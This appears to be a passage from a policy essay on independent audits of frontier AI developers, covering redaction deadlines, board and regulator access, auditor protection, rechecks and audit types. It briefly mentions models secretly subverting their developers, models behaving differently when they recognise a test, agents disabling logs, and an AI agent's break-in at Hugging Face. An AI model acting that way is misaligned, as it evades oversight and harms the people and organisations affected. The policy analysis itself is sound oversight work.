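A time limit on redaction could be a deadline for the developer to request cuts, such as 30 days, after which the auditor publishes. It could also limit how long each cut lasts, so that the auditor restores the passage a year later or once the developer has fixed the fault. The Forum's letter seems to mean a deadline for requests.

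A deadline stops a developer from delaying a report until nobody cares about it. It suits details of a security hole, which are dangerous only until the hole is fixed, but not instructions for making a weapon, which stay dangerous. It also may not suit trade secrets, which can keep their value for years.

OpenAI's request for time to fix problems before publication is reasonable for the same reason. METR and Redwood's summary appeared about ten weeks after their pilot ended. By then OpenAI had told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. If a developer gets a delay to repair something, the auditor should be able to check the repair before publishing.

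Neither kind of time limit defines what counts as confidential, and a broad definition would undo most of the Forum's third condition, so someone outside the management has to compare the full report with the redacted one.

### Who should see the full report?

Brundage and colleagues would give the unredacted report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The auditor should send the directors their copy itself, at the same time as the executives get theirs, so that no executive can keep a bad finding from the people who could overrule her.

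Directors may want the launch as much as the executives do, though, or may not understand 61 pages about monitoring software. A regulator has less reason to favour the launch and can judge whether the redactions were justified. But every extra copy increases the risk of a leak, and a regulator without technical staff may file the report without acting on it. It makes sense to send the full report to the board after every audit, and to a regulator when the findings concern the company's own conduct or a serious danger to the public.

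### Protecting auditors from retaliation

A developer could punish an auditor by suing it, cutting its funding or refusing to work with it again. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop supported such protection, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

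These measures work best against open retaliation, such as a lawsuit, which leaves a public record. A developer can also retaliate by not renewing an auditor's contract, and it needn't give a reason. A fixed term that the developer can't shorten would protect an auditor during the job. If an outside body assigned the next auditor, the developer also couldn't punish an auditor by withholding renewal.

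The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators but not the employees who help them. Those employees might reasonably want the same protection after OpenAI's dismissals in the autumn.

### Checking the auditor's work

A body independent of the developer could check AI audits by picking finished ones at random and having a second auditor repeat part of the work on the same model and records. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could run such checks. It would resemble the board that oversees American financial auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

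Suppose an auditor can gain one future contract by softening a finding. If a second auditor rechecks one report in five and notices half of the softened findings in the reports it rechecks, the first auditor has a 10% chance of exposure. To be deterred, it would have to stand to lose more than ten contracts if exposed. A smaller penalty is enough when the developer neither chooses nor pays the auditor, because the developer then has less to offer for leniency. Rechecks and independent selection therefore work better together.

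AI systems are harder to recheck than a road or a chimney because they change quickly. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring while METR and Redwood were testing it, so their findings describe the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July. A second auditor who arrived in September would have tested a different version. To make backchecks possible, the developer would have to keep dated copies of the model and its logs, which would give thieves more to steal.

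The second auditor also needs to keep its tests secret, because a developer that saw them could prepare for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that could protect both the auditor's tests and the developer's model.

The Forum's second condition, which asks developers to host several organisations, is a weaker check. If one organisation studies biology and another studies deception, neither is likely to notice the other's mistakes.

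### Four kinds of audit

The threshold calculated earlier depends on how much an auditor learns with the developer's help, how often the developer withholds evidence and how much harm a leak would do. These factors vary between audits, so the best division of powers does too. The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Audit | Need for the developer's help | Temptation to withhold | Harm from a leak | Powers that should move | What the developer can keep |
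|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test before release | Moderate: a version without safety filters, and computing power | Moderate: mainly over how much time to allow | Low through a remote connection; very high if someone steals the weights | Choice of auditor, payment, minimum length and publication, because a launch date creates pressure on all of them | Opening the systems, because a remote connection is usually enough |
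| Review of a safety case | High: the evidence is spread across teams | High: the developer picks the evidence | High: the evidence may reveal training methods | Choice, payment and publication; the auditor also decides which claims to test | Writing the safety case, because it knows its own reasoning; running the secure room |
| Investigation after an incident | Very high: the developer usually holds most of the logs | Very high: it may face lawsuits and fines | Moderate: lower once it has fixed the fault | All five powers, and the decision to investigate at all | A short period for urgent repairs; correcting factual errors |
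| Continuous monitoring of training | Very high, for months | Moderate on most days; very high after a warning sign | Very high: training methods are among its main secrets | Payment, the choice of what to sample, and the right to alert the board and a regulator | Choosing from an approved list, security, and some control over when details become public |

Even where the power to open the systems moves, the developer's engineers still have to do the work.

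### Testing abilities before release

A developer has good reason to want an accurate capability test, since it would also suffer if its model helped someone build a weapon. It is more tempted to limit testing to the last few days before launch than to distort the results, so control over the time allowed is the most useful power to move away from the developer. A standard could require 20 business days of testing for each major new model and fewer for a minor update, with any exception stated in the auditor's report.

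The auditor mainly has to learn what the model can do, not how the company trained it, so the auditor can usually work remotely. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe security measures for remote evaluations that would protect the evaluator as well as the developer's data. Once the product is on sale, other researchers can test it too, which exposes some careless audits, though the public version's filters may hide an ability the auditor should have found.

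The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers may lack the data or expertise to test in highly specialised or classified areas. So a government laboratory that knows which details of a weapon are hardest to discover should set the questions for audits in that area, even if the developer chooses the testers for all other audits.

### Reviewing a safety case

OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. The safety case must include its assumptions and remaining uncertainties. For example, a company might argue that its agents can safely write code for internal use because a monitor would catch any attempt to disable the logs.

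The developer should write the case, because an outsider would have to guess at the developer's reasons. But a claim can be true and still leave out the main danger. For example, the monitor might work perfectly on one model while the developer runs a newer one without it. The auditor should therefore be able to test any claim and report when the case lacks a claim it needs.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that Apollo considers necessary for addressing the danger that a model secretly subverts its developers. The claims are about training, testing, internal use and detection. Apollo later set out to check the same four at OpenAI.

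A gap in the evidence for one claim can weaken the whole case. If an auditor is 99% sure of each of three claims and 70% sure of a fourth, and the claims are independent, it can be only about 68% sure that all four are true. A developer that withholds the records behind a single claim could leave the auditor unable to endorse the case, or tempt it to endorse the three claims it could check and mention the fourth in a footnote.

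OpenAI also wants assessors to check whether its staff followed the conditions in a safety case. To do this, assessors need records of the company's decisions as well as access to its models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce's second assessment at OpenAI, planned for early 2027, should include information on how test results influence releases. This would provide some of the evidence on conduct that the first round mostly lacks.

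### Investigating an incident

The case for taking powers away from the developer is strongest after an incident, when it has the most to lose and usually holds nearly all the evidence. Investigating critical incidents is one of OpenAI's four areas for assessment, but under a voluntary scheme the developer decides which incidents are critical and whether to call anyone in. A law should instead define what triggers an investigation, for example any case in which an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems.

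A regulator could choose the investigators before an incident and pay them a retainer. The developer then can't spend the first week looking for a friendly team, and the investigators can learn its systems in advance. The law should also require the developer to preserve the logs from the moment it discovers the incident. Otherwise, its software may delete some of them on schedule while the investigators are still negotiating for access.

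Leaks are a smaller concern than in the other audits because the most sensitive facts are often about a weakness the developer will soon fix. The investigators could publish the basic facts within weeks and the technical details after the repair. Lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit might want to use the report, which would make staff more cautious in interviews. Limiting the use of interview notes in court could help, but might also make it harder for victims to prove their case.

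### Monitoring training as it happens

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

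Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Records of real training and internal use can reduce this problem because a model is less likely to mistake those activities for a test, though it might still notice the monitoring.

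In what Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment, the auditor examines saved versions of the model from different stages of training, the model's attempts at training tasks, what the training rewarded, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Much of this material would be very valuable to a rival, so the developer has a strong claim to control security, including where the auditors work and which devices they use.

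The developer also has a fair claim to some say in who the auditors are, because they will work with its staff for months and a bad match would waste everyone's time. It could choose them from an approved list, provided they move on after a fixed term and are paid from a pool. But it shouldn't decide which parts of the training run they examine. If the auditors draw random samples from the training records themselves, the developer can't steer them away from a week when something went wrong.

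Brundage and colleagues want findings about fast-changing systems to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. During training, that could happen within days. Frequent public reports would be of little use and might reveal the developer's methods. A prompt private warning to the board and a regulator therefore matters more, and the public report should come after the run ends.

### Will strict terms drive developers away?

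A developer that dislikes these terms can refuse a voluntary audit. METR and Redwood let this risk influence how they wrote and redacted their Hugging Face report.

Suppose auditors would report 60% of a developer's serious faults under strict terms and 40% under weak ones. If every developer accepts the weak terms but only half accept the strict ones, auditors would report only 30% of serious faults across the industry under the strict terms, compared with 40% under the weak ones. Strict terms would lead to more reported faults only if more than two-thirds of developers accepted them. That share would have to be even higher if the developers with the most faults were the most likely to refuse.

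Anthropic's behaviour in October suggests that developers will accept some firm terms. The company was still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Ten days later, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR had worked with Anthropic before and has a strong reputation, so a new auditor might not get the same terms.

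Auditors can also choose which terms to insist on. In their summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood accepted escorts and used company devices that never left the premises, and they still found important vulnerabilities. The limits on what they could publish were much worse for readers. An auditor should usually accept security restrictions before it accepts limits on disclosing the conditions it worked under.

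Auditors can also insist on a term more easily when every other auditor does. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for being able to set different terms for each of its four assessors. If all the respected organisations adopted AEF-1 as a minimum, a developer couldn't get more favourable terms by switching between them. It could still hire a consultancy that hadn't adopted AEF-1, but readers would notice the missing disclosure.

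The law should require developers to cooperate with incident audits, even if other audits remain voluntary for a while. Persuasion isn't enough after an incident, because a company in serious trouble may decide that any investigation is worse than none.

### Could weak audits delay binding ones?

Voluntary audits can also give politicians a reason not to legislate. NPR noted that the White House Accord signalled that the government would not regulate for now. A legislator who hears that four respected organisations are already auditing OpenAI may feel less urgency to act, without learning how narrow their assignments are.

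The signatories of the Forum's letter seem aware of this danger. They describe embedded evaluation as a complement to broader oversight and want governments or others to standardise and enforce such conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

But there is little evidence so far that voluntary audits have held back legislation. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, after METR had assessed four developers with their consent. Voluntary inspection can also lead to stronger oversight. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, part of a system of independent inspection that now covers cars and medical devices.

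Lawmakers can also learn from early audits what to require. The summer pilot showed that outsiders can examine a developer's internal code on its premises within three weeks and find faults its staff had missed. SecureBio had four days, which shows why a law might need to set a minimum length for audits. Lawmakers can learn this only if auditors are free to publish their terms, so an auditor that agrees to keep a developer's refusal secret delays a binding rule more than one that accepts a narrow scope and discloses it.
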